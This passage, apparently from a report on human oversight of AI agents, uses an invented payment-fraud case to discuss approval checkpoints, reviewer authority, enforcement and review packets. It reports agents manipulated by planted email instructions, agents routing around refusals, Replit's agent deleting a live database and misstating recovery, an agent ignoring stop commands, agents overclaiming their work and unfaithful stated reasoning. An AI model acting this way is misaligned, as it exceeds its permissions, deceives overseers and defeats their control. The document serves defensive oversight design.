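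One way to do this is for the software to keep a running total of what the company has paid to an account since a person last confirmed that account. The second payment of $12,000 would bring the total to $24,000 and trigger a review. A thief could respond by spreading payments across 40 accounts, so the software would also need a combined total for all recently added accounts.

An early step can also change how the software treats later ones. After a change of bank details, the software could mark the account as unconfirmed and hold every payment to it, however small, until someone has phoned the supplier. If the mark expired after a week, a thief who had changed the details could wait until then and receive the payments.

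*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an agreed standard, describes the pattern behind the $480,000 theft. In this pattern, an authorised payer uses a valid signature to send money to new payee details. Confirming the payer's identity does not prevent this, because an agent with permission to pay can still send an instruction that differs from its mandate.

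These controls catch only combinations that somebody thought to look for. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the harmful sequence ended with a file going to the right person under the right name, and no running total of payments would have detected it.

### SAFR: four outcomes for a proposed action

Financial institutions have begun to combine such controls in one system. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR puts a "governance checkpoint" between each decision an agent makes and its execution. The checkpoint has four outcomes. Software settles three of them, and a person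 is involved only in the fourth, when the system passes the action to them.

Each proposed action comes with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), from a network of law firms, describes the four components that use it:

- Agent identity confirms that the action comes from a registered agent.
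- The controls repository holds the rules that may apply, drawn from the institution's policies, regulations, product rules and the user's mandate.
- The disposition engine checks the action against those rules and selects an outcome.
- The audit log keeps a tamper-evident record of every decision.

The engine can execute the action automatically, let it proceed but flag it for monitoring ("observe"), pause it for a person to decide ("escalate"), or deny it. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors for choosing among these: reversibility, the money involved, severity for the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or unusual the action is. The post promotes a monitoring software company, but its list is useful because it includes customer effects and regulation, which p × L × d leaves out.

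The payments company could configure such an engine to execute a $2,000 payment to a long-standing supplier, escalate any payment above $15,000, and deny payments to unconfirmed accounts. The engine could observe corrections to invoice references, because they are easy to undo. Observing would be a poor choice for bank transfers, because the money would have left before anyone looked at the flag.

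According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can have its agents produce the envelope or install a gateway that intercepts the requests existing agents send to other systems. An envelope is only as reliable as the information in it. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that planted instructions could lead an agent to submit a false but internally consistent account. Even an accurate envelope might not have prevented the theft. On Wednesday a recognised agent proposed a payment to the account in the supplier record, and a reviewer who received only those facts could have approved it again.

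SAFR is not binding. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2025) had already proposed separate guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, which set out supervisory expectations, including on human oversight. PYMNTS reports that MAS told parliament in August 2026 that it was still finalising these guidelines and that they would cover agents. A bank that ignores SAFR may therefore still have to satisfy MAS about how people oversee its agents.

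There is little evidence so far that SAFR works. Rajah & Tann Asia's summary of the case studies, which include payments and wealth management, mentions gains in efficiency and consistency but gives no figures for errors caught or missed. In The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*, Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, a compliance-software company, says that many banks are still running AI pilots in controlled environments.

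In November, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun announced a "know your agent" protocol, which would let a bank see whom a customer's agent represents and what it is authorised to do. MAS has since released an open-source implementation for experiments, according to *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026). The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* also reports Chia's view that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger controls.

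### When no reviewer answers in time

An action that waits for a person needs a deadline and a default. The SAFR white paper, as Boksic quotes it, criticizes escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline or audit record.

The first reviewer's deadline should leave time for somebody else to decide. If the bank's cut-off for same-day payments is 4 p.m., the company might give the first reviewer until 1 p.m. and a deputy until 3 p.m. Some requests will run late even if there are enough reviewers for an average day. A day with 20% more requests than usual would have about 64, four more than the two reviewers can handle.

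If nobody responds to a request to approve an irreversible action, the agent should usually wait. If payments went out automatically without a response, a thief could send a request late on a Friday and hope that nobody saw it. The company would also be unable to name anyone who had decided to pay.

But waiting for a review can make a payment late. Suppose that costs the company $200. A review of the $480,000 payment saves $576 on average, so it is worth a day's wait. A review of a $20,000 payment saves only $24, so the company would lose less on average by paying on time without a review. If it accepts that reasoning, it should set a higher threshold for urgent payments in advance. Someone with authority will then have chosen to take the risk, which is easier to defend than releasing a payment because a timer ran out.

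Waiting for approval is sometimes more dangerous than acting without it. An agent that protects a computer network might ask to disconnect a machine that an attacker is using. If nobody answers, the attack could spread overnight, whereas reconnecting a machine takes minutes. The better default is to disconnect it and have a person review the action afterwards.

The software should record an expired request as undecided, because "rejected" would imply somebody had judged it. Approvals should expire too. If a reviewer approves a payment on Wednesday that is due to go out on Friday, the software should check that the account and amount are still the same before sending it.

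### The case for automated limits

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology news site *The Register* in June 2026 that organisations rely too much on approvals. According to *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Clubic's French report on the interview, he argued that people who approve an agent's actions start carefully, then become less careful and finally do the job badly. He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Amazon therefore prefers automated policies that determine what an agent may do.

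The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon. In Clubic's more qualified account, Google Cloud's Francis deSouza expects agents to handle most routine security tasks under human supervision, and IBM's executives want people to remain accountable at every stage without approving every action. In November 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, called for tighter controls, limits on access and continuous monitoring of agents, according to Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026). Companies that sell agents have an interest in showing that customers need fewer reviewers, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

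For most actions, automated limits are cheaper and faster than human review. Careful human review of all 600 payments would cost $10,800 a day. Code can compare every payment with a list of confirmed accounts almost instantly, and it will treat the 300th payment the same way as the first. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment also stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did.

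A limit that stopped the agent from changing bank details could also have prevented the theft, because the supplier record would still have held the right account on Wednesday. But suppliers do change banks, so an employee would have to make the eight changes a day and confirm that they were genuine. The company would then depend on that employee checking carefully on Monday, rather than on Wednesday's reviewer.

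Limits work only for conditions that someone foresaw and could express in code. A rule that allowed payments only to accounts in the supplier record would have let the $480,000 through. Limits can also block legitimate actions. If they wrongly stopped 1% of payments, someone would have to decide what to do with six a day. Monitoring can help with what the limits miss, but bank transfers would have to be held before they go out, since an alert cannot bring the money back.

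Brandwine also said that an agent told to upgrade a database might treat deleting it as a valid step, even if no attacker has interfered. If the system refuses without giving a reason, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. Brandwine reported much better results when Amazon gave the reason, such as the effect on live systems, and he recommends putting the constraint in the original instructions. Likewise, a human reviewer who rejects a payment should tell the agent why, and the software should block other routes to the same payment in case the explanation doesn't work.

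After a series of outages, Amazon itself began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The two positions are compatible, because a code change can usually wait for an expert, while an agent may request several approvals a minute.

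Neither The Decoder nor PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) reports whether outages became less frequent. PC Gamer says that only some of the incidents involved AI coding tools and that Amazon has tended to describe earlier ones as access problems, which better limits might have prevented. It also reports that Amazon has laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. If the remaining senior engineers receive more changes than they can read, their approvals are likely to suffer from the fatigue Brandwine describes.

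## Authority: the power to refuse, change or stop an action

A reviewer has authority over a payment only if their refusal keeps the money in the company's account. This requires three kinds of authority, and a company can provide any two without the third.

Formal authority is a written mandate that names the reviewer, lists the actions they may decide on and sets limits, such as a maximum amount. Practical authority means the reviewer can use the mandate because they have enough time, understand the work and will not suffer for refusing. Technical authority means the software cannot carry out the action without the reviewer's decision. The legal tests described earlier require a reviewer with the power to change a decision, but they barely cover how software should enforce that power.

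| Missing authority | Example in the payments company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | An experienced clerk has time to check payments and a login that can block them, but the mandate lets only managers decide payments above $100,000 | The clerk blocks the $480,000 payment, and a manager releases it that afternoon |
| Practical | A reviewer has the mandate and a working "reject" button, but only 72 seconds per payment and a bonus that shrinks with each late one | The reviewer approves |
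| Technical | A reviewer has the mandate, the time and the training, but the agent holds the bank credentials and only its prompt tells it to wait | The reviewer refuses, and the agent can pay anyway |

Formal authority matters for approvals too. If the clerk had released the payment, the company could not have shown an auditor that anyone entitled to commit $480,000 had done so.

A mandate can set different limits for approving and refusing. A wrong approval could lose the company $480,000, while a wrong hold usually delays a payment by a day, so the company might let the clerk hold any payment but approve only small ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar rule at rocket launches, where the controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The mandate should also name who can overrule a reviewer, because otherwise anyone more senior may get a refusal reversed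 by complaining.

### Meaningful human control

Much of the philosophical debate about what it takes for people to control a machine that acts without them began with autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies to AI systems more widely. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), both conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility.

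*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. On Wednesday, the reason to pay $480,000 was that the payments company owed it to a supplier. Once the account belonged to a thief, that reason no longer supported the transfer. The payment still went through, so the system failed to track the reason that mattered most.

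The payment system did respond to the reviewer's click, and a rejection would have stopped the payment. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish immediate (proximal) reasons, such as the reviewer's decision, from more distant (distal) ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge exactly when it should, yet fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the payment system carried out the reviewer's decision to release the money but did not serve the company's aim of paying only its real suppliers.

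The result for the tracing condition is less certain, because the reviewer may not have known that the agent could change bank details without review. The company still meets at least the technical part of the condition if the manager who designed the queue knew, but it fails the condition if nobody did.

Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track the reasons that really count for or against an action, whatever motivates the person reviewing it. A tired reviewer may mainly want to empty the queue, and a system that paid everything at once would satisfy that wish. But a good reason not to pay a thief might apply to anyone, so a system could respond to it without being under this company's control. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a role. A finance manager, unlike a passer-by, has a duty to protect the company's money.

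They also argue that people should exercise much of their control before an agent starts. The person delegating the work would write down the work's purposes, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back. For example, the payments company could forbid the agent to change bank details based only on an email. Software would still have to enforce these limits, as it would with an approved plan.

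### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
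- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what they could do about the risk
- self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests.

Wednesday's reviewer had causal power if the "reject" button worked. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the person influence. The reviewer lacked epistemic access because the screen did not show Monday's change. Self-control is doubtful for someone who handles 300 similar payments a day, because monotonous work can make it impossible to stay attentive. The reviewer's intentions may have been good, but a bonus for paying on time would create a conflicting incentive. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager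 who must both correct unfairness and invite only the best candidates.

Employers can influence all four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links them to research on job design and suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make appropriate intentions more likely, though such work cannot rule out bad ones.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective reviewer is therefore a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Under this definition, Wednesday's reviewer would be excused because they did not know about the change. Read literally, so would a reviewer who chose not to open the change history when they could have. For such cases, the definition needs the earlier principle that not having looked is a poor defence.

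The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same company. If the payments company adopted the automatic hold on unconfirmed accounts described earlier, its system might satisfy tracking and tracing even if the reviewer at the end of the queue was ineffective. An organisation needs to ask both whether its controls work as a whole and whether the person it names can do what it expects of them.

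### Replit and the email agent

Two well-known failures involved people who knew what they wanted, were paying attention and had every right to refuse. They lacked technical authority.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's programming agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could.

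The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes without letting the agent make them. Both measures limit what the agent can do even if it ignores an instruction.

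The other case comes from Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she described asking an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she could delete or archive, and to do nothing until she confirmed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails in bulk. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

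By her own account, Yue thought that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software summarises earlier parts of a long conversation to make room, and that the summary had left out her instruction. Whatever the cause, her messages only gave the model more text to interpret. A control on her phone that withdrew the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked regardless of how the model responded to her messages.

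### How software enforces an approval

Security engineers have long required systems to check every attempt to use a protected resource, a principle called complete mediation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They, too, reject prompts as a means of enforcement. Training can make a model less likely to propose unauthorised actions, but an independent component has to make the final check. They would require fresh human approval for payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions.

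The mechanisms they review include permissions that cover a single call, limits on use and time, and early withdrawal. The payments company could combine them as follows:

1. The agent proposes a payment. A separate approval service stores the exact account number, amount, currency, invoice and payment date.
2. The service shows these details to a reviewer, who signs in with credentials that the agent cannot use.
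3. If the reviewer approves, the service issues a digitally signed permission. It contains the reviewer's identity, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the payment, which is a short code calculated from the stored details.
4. The payment gateway, the only component with the bank credentials, calculates the fingerprint again from the payment it is about to send. It refuses if the codes differ, the permission has expired, someone has already used the number or the amount exceeds the reviewer's mandate.
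5. Otherwise the gateway marks the number as used and sends the payment.

If the agent changes one digit of the account number after approval, the fingerprints will not match. It cannot use one approval to pay twice or save an approval for next month. It cannot approve its own request, because it cannot sign in as the reviewer or produce the service's signature. If the reviewer corrects the amount, the service must issue a permission for the corrected payment. These protections fail if the agent can reach the bank by another route, so no other component should hold the credentials.

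Surapani and colleagues point out that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. Software around the payment agent could detect that the new bank details came from an email, whereas the gateway would receive only an account and an amount. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together.

One of their design principles is that an agent with permission to read untrusted material should not automatically keep its power to make changes in the same session. Under this principle, once the agent had read the email on Monday, the software would have required new authorisation before letting it edit the supplier record. This guards against the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit.

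Stopping an agent also means cancelling permissions it already has. In one test the review proposes, a user gives an agent permission to query a database for an hour, then withdraws it after 45 minutes. The system must reject a query at minute 50, even if the agent still has its old credentials, and must have a rule for any query already running when permission ended.

Current products provide only part of this. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, but did not test the service in use. They found that every call goes through a permission check, but the permission identifies the agent's role and not the person the agent is acting for.

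Enforcement would not have stopped Wednesday's theft, because the reviewer approved the payment to the thief's account. Surapani and colleagues note that a digital signature proves that someone used a particular key but cannot prove that the person understood or intended the result.

### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Finance departments split payment duties so that no one person can both create and release a payment. The traditional reason, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, is that people miss their own mistakes. The payments company broke this rule when it let one agent edit suppliers' records and prepare payments to them. It should give these tasks separate credentials, and nobody who asks the agent to make a payment should be able to approve it. Another copy of the same model is a weaker checker than a person with different information, because both copies may misread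 an email in the same way.

For its largest payments, the company could require two approvals. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, a second review of a $480,000 payment costs $18 and prevents a further $230 of expected loss. If five payments a day exceed $250,000, their second reviews would take five of the seven places the company had left for random checks.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on both people doing a full check. Each may check less carefully because the other will also look, a tendency called diffusion of responsibility. If this reduced each reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 35%, the pair would catch about 58% of errors, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer, at twice the staffing cost.

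Some evidence suggests that pairs catch fewer errors than the arithmetic implies. In flight-simulation experiments, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by relying on automation. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines in a children's hospital and found that only about 1% of the doses that required a double check received an independent one. In most cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, and these checks did not clearly reduce errors compared with a single check. Neither study involved payments or AI agents, but they suggest that a company should not count two signatures as two independent reviews.

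Two reviewers are more likely to judge independently if neither sees the other's decision first. The company can also give them different checks, so that neither can assume the other has already done the same one. For example, one could compare the invoice with the contract while the other phones the supplier.

### Escalation and protection for refusing

A reviewer who is unsure, or whose refusal is challenged, needs someone to refer the decision to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written path for AI laboratories that takes a concern to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A shorter path would do for supplier payments. The reviewer could refer a disputed payment to the financial controller and then to the finance director, and the payment would be held in the meantime. A purchasing manager who needs the supplier's goods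 should not be able to overrule a refusal. Whoever does overrule it should give reasons under their own name.

People also have to use these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Refusing must also be safe for the reviewer. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull the andon cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for people who challenge decisions at AI laboratories, including keeping their names out of public summaries. A payments company could withhold a reviewer's name from the supplier and from colleagues who wanted the payment made.

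Paperwork can also put pressure on reviewers. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after overriding a system may avoid overriding it, even when they think it is wrong. Requiring reasons for approvals too, as suggested earlier, would remove the difference in paperwork between approving and overriding. Managers should also leave justified holds out of the late-payment figures they use to assess reviewers.

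### A named owner and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while they can still change the outcome. They want AI laboratories, and organisations that use AI, to say publicly who has this power. An answer should name the person who owns each consequential decision and give the date the arrangement began. It should include a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has done either.

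The owner of a decision need not be the reviewer. At the payments company, a finance manager might own the choice of which payments go to review, while a reviewer owns each release. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose and an expiry date. The register addresses the problem of agents that keep running after the person who started them has moved on. The researchers cite a survey done for a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents, but describe the figure as rough.

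The company could test its stop control with a one-dollar payment between two of its own accounts. A reviewer refuses the payment, and an observer checks that the money does not move. In a harder test, someone away from the office withdraws the agent's access while it is working, as Yue needed to do, and the observer records how many more actions the agent completes.

None of this shows that the proposals reduce harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate them with fifty older examples, from football referees to nuclear launch keys, but do not present these as evidence. Three of the authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that naming someone can encourage defensive decisions. They say the name is not meant to make one person answer for an institution's failure, but an organisation under pressure may still use it that way.

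### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can, by accident or design, absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and many accounts of the accident focused on the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish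 accepts that the pilots made errors, but argues that automation had left them with little practice for when they had to take over.

Blame can be hard to divide between an operator and a company, as it was after a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, but she had no control over Uber's staffing or the car's design.

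Overseers may view their own role differently than the people who blame them do. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Their view seems fair, but an employer could still name them in the incident report.

### Responsibility should not exceed control

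These arguments support designing checkpoints so that nobody takes more blame for an outcome than their control over it justifies. This is fairer, because a person who could neither foresee nor prevent a loss does not meet the usual conditions for moral responsibility. It also helps prevent further losses, because punishing a powerless reviewer will not stop the next theft and gives the managers who could stop it less reason to act.

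Control here has to include opportunities to intervene that the person could reasonably have used. Otherwise, reviewers could escape responsibility by never opening a file, and the safety operator could escape it by looking at her phone.

The rule is less lenient than it may seem, because it is compatible with people answering for some harm that was nobody's fault, as organisations often do. Baum and colleagues defend a form of this that they call strict moral answerability. In their view, a person who sets an agent to work owes others an explanation if it causes harm, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. This fits the rule because owing an explanation is different from deserving blame, and the duty falls on someone who had some control.

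In Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can share responsibility for the same risk, so people who each control a small part of a system can together be responsible for the whole. For the $480,000 payment, the company can list the choices that led to the loss and find who controlled each one.

| Choice | Who controlled it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the payment on Wednesday | The reviewer | Any check they could have made with the information and time they had |
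| Leaving changes of bank details out of the queue | The manager who designed the checkpoint | Monday's unreviewed change |
| Giving two reviewers 600 payments a day | The executive who set staffing levels | The lack of time for careful review |
| Letting one agent edit supplier records and prepare payments | The person who approved its permissions | The missing separation of duties |

If the company wants its reviewers to answer for missed fraud, it has to give them the change history, time to call suppliers, and software that enforces their refusals. If it decides this costs too much, the person who made that decision should be named as its owner.

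## Context: what the reviewer must be able to see and check

A reviewer has enough context when the available information would let a competent person discover if the action is wrong. The reviewer on Wednesday could refuse the $480,000 payment but had no way to find out why they should.

A line on the screen generally helps the reviewer only if it would look different when the action is wrong. After Monday's change, a fraudulent payment and a genuine one would both match the supplier record, so the match on Wednesday's screen was no evidence that the payment was genuine. A line showing that the account was two days old would have been a reason to worry. If one change of bank details in 50 is fraudulent, as assumed earlier, the first payment to a new account is ten times as likely to be wrong as an average payment. The expected saving from a careful review of the $480,000 then rises from $576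 to $5,760.

A screen that reveals one kind of error may miss another. A list of recent invoices, for example, would expose a duplicate but not a stolen account. The company therefore has to start from the ways a payment can go wrong and make sure the screen has at least one line that would reveal each. Some errors can only be found by checking outside the system, so the reviewer also needs a way to do that, such as a telephone number from the original contract.

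Giving the reviewer more information may not give them enough context. The agent's complete log would contain Monday's change, but perhaps among thousands of other entries. An explanation from the agent may not help either, because on Wednesday it could have accurately said that the payee matched the record without mentioning Monday's change.

### Checks that cannot reveal the error

People often check an agent's work in ways that could not expose its faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to each build six small functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

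Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. They did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71, but the extra work was often generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code. They examined the relevant risk and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

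One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. Wednesday's reviewer compared the payee with the altered record, which likewise could not reveal that the record had been altered.

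Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This is why the definition refers to a competent reviewer. The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate would not apply to other work.

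### What belongs in a review packet

A review packet is the set of information that the software shows the reviewer for one decision. For a consequential action, it should contain eight things:

- The exact action. "Pay supplier invoice" describes the right payment and the wrong one equally well, so the reviewer needs the account, amount, currency and date that the gateway will send to the bank. In 2025 thieves stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after people there approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens.
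- The change from the current state. If the agent can edit the current record, the software has to compare the action with the last version that a person confirmed. Otherwise it will find no difference.
- The original sources and their origin. The reviewer should be able to open the email itself and see who sent it. Surapani and colleagues separate the question of who delegated authority from the question of where content came from. The agent may have permission to read an inbox, but outsiders can put instructions in it.
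- What nobody has checked. A reviewer who sees "invoice matched" may assume that somebody also confirmed the bank account. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems could clarify what a passed check establishes and highlight the requirements that remain untested.
- The alternatives. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a doubtful reviewer may not think of holding the payment for a phone call.
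- The consequences, and whether anyone can reverse them. The reviewer needs these to decide how much doubt is acceptable.
- The rule that triggered the review. A reviewer who knows that the software stopped a payment because the account is new will look at the account. One who knows only that it exceeded $15,000 will probably look at the amount.
- Related earlier steps. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed what had led up to them.

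Here is a packet for Wednesday's payment. The account endings and times are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Part | What the reviewer sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay $480,000 today to the account ending 9026 | The instruction waiting at the payment gateway |
| Change | The last 14 payments to this supplier went to the account ending 4471. This would be the first to 9026 | The company's bank statements |
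| Original sources | The invoice; the contract, with the supplier's phone number; Monday's email asking for the new account, from an outside sender | The document archive and the mail server |
| Not checked | Nobody has phoned the supplier about the new account | The log of confirmation calls |
| Alternatives | Hold until the supplier confirms, refuse, or refer to the financial controller | The reviewer's mandate |
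| Consequences | The company may be unable to recover the money once sent. Paying tomorrow costs about $200 | The bank's terms and the contract |
| Rule | Payment above $15,000 | The approval service |
| Earlier steps | Monday, 10:12: email arrives. 10:15: the agent replaces 4471 with 9026 in the supplier record. No review | The record system's change log |

The "Change" line reveals the new bank details because the software compares the payment with the bank statements, where the old account still appears. The other lines help the reviewer decide what to do by showing that the new account came from an unconfirmed email, and that a day's delay costs $200 while a mistake could cost $480,000.

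Every entry comes from a source that the agent cannot edit. The packet is short enough to read in about a minute, which leaves most of a 12-minute review for the call to the supplier. With the packet, a reviewer can discover the fraud, though a hurried one could still approve the payment. The company should also keep the packet as the reviewer saw it, because an outsider will need that version later.

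This packet suits cases of stolen accounts. To spot an invoice for goods that never arrived, the reviewer would also need the warehouse's delivery record. A packet for a loan refusal would need different contents, such as the applicant's payslips beside the income figure the agent took from them.

### Why the agent's summary is weak evidence

Agents often misreport their own work, so letting the agent write the packet is risky, even though it would save effort. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review, with tasks such as auditing a billing service's security and checking mathematical proofs. The researchers prompted the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and each model could read all of a task's files at once.

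The researchers then compared each final report with the log. An agent counted as having covered a file if it received even one line unique to that file. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

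These rates will not transfer directly to supplier payments, because reviewing files is a different task and another AI model classified the reports. But a payments company should expect the same kind of failure. A reviewer might read in a summary that the agent checked the invoice against the contract when it never opened the contract.

Users describe similar problems outside experiments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, counted 679 cases in which an agent misreported its actions. In one, an agent said it had finished an update, but the user later found that one of 15 files had not changed.

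Good writing can lead a reviewer to trust a packet more than they should. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A packet should therefore link to the contract itself so the reviewer can read the relevant clause.

Software can check some of an agent's claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a recommendation to tie an agent's status reports to the commands it ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system. At the payments company, "contract checked" would appear in the status report only if the log showed that the agent had opened the contract. Even then, that entry in the report would not show that the agent had understood the contract.

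### Whether stated reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can look like better evidence than a summary because it seems to show how the model reached its decision.

Researchers have questioned the reliability of models' stated reasoning since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that cues planted in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, influenced models' answers without appearing in that reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Companies have since released much newer models, which these studies did not test.

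In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated this kind of test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions with six types of hint, and in 10,276 cases a hint influenced the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with a suggested answer.

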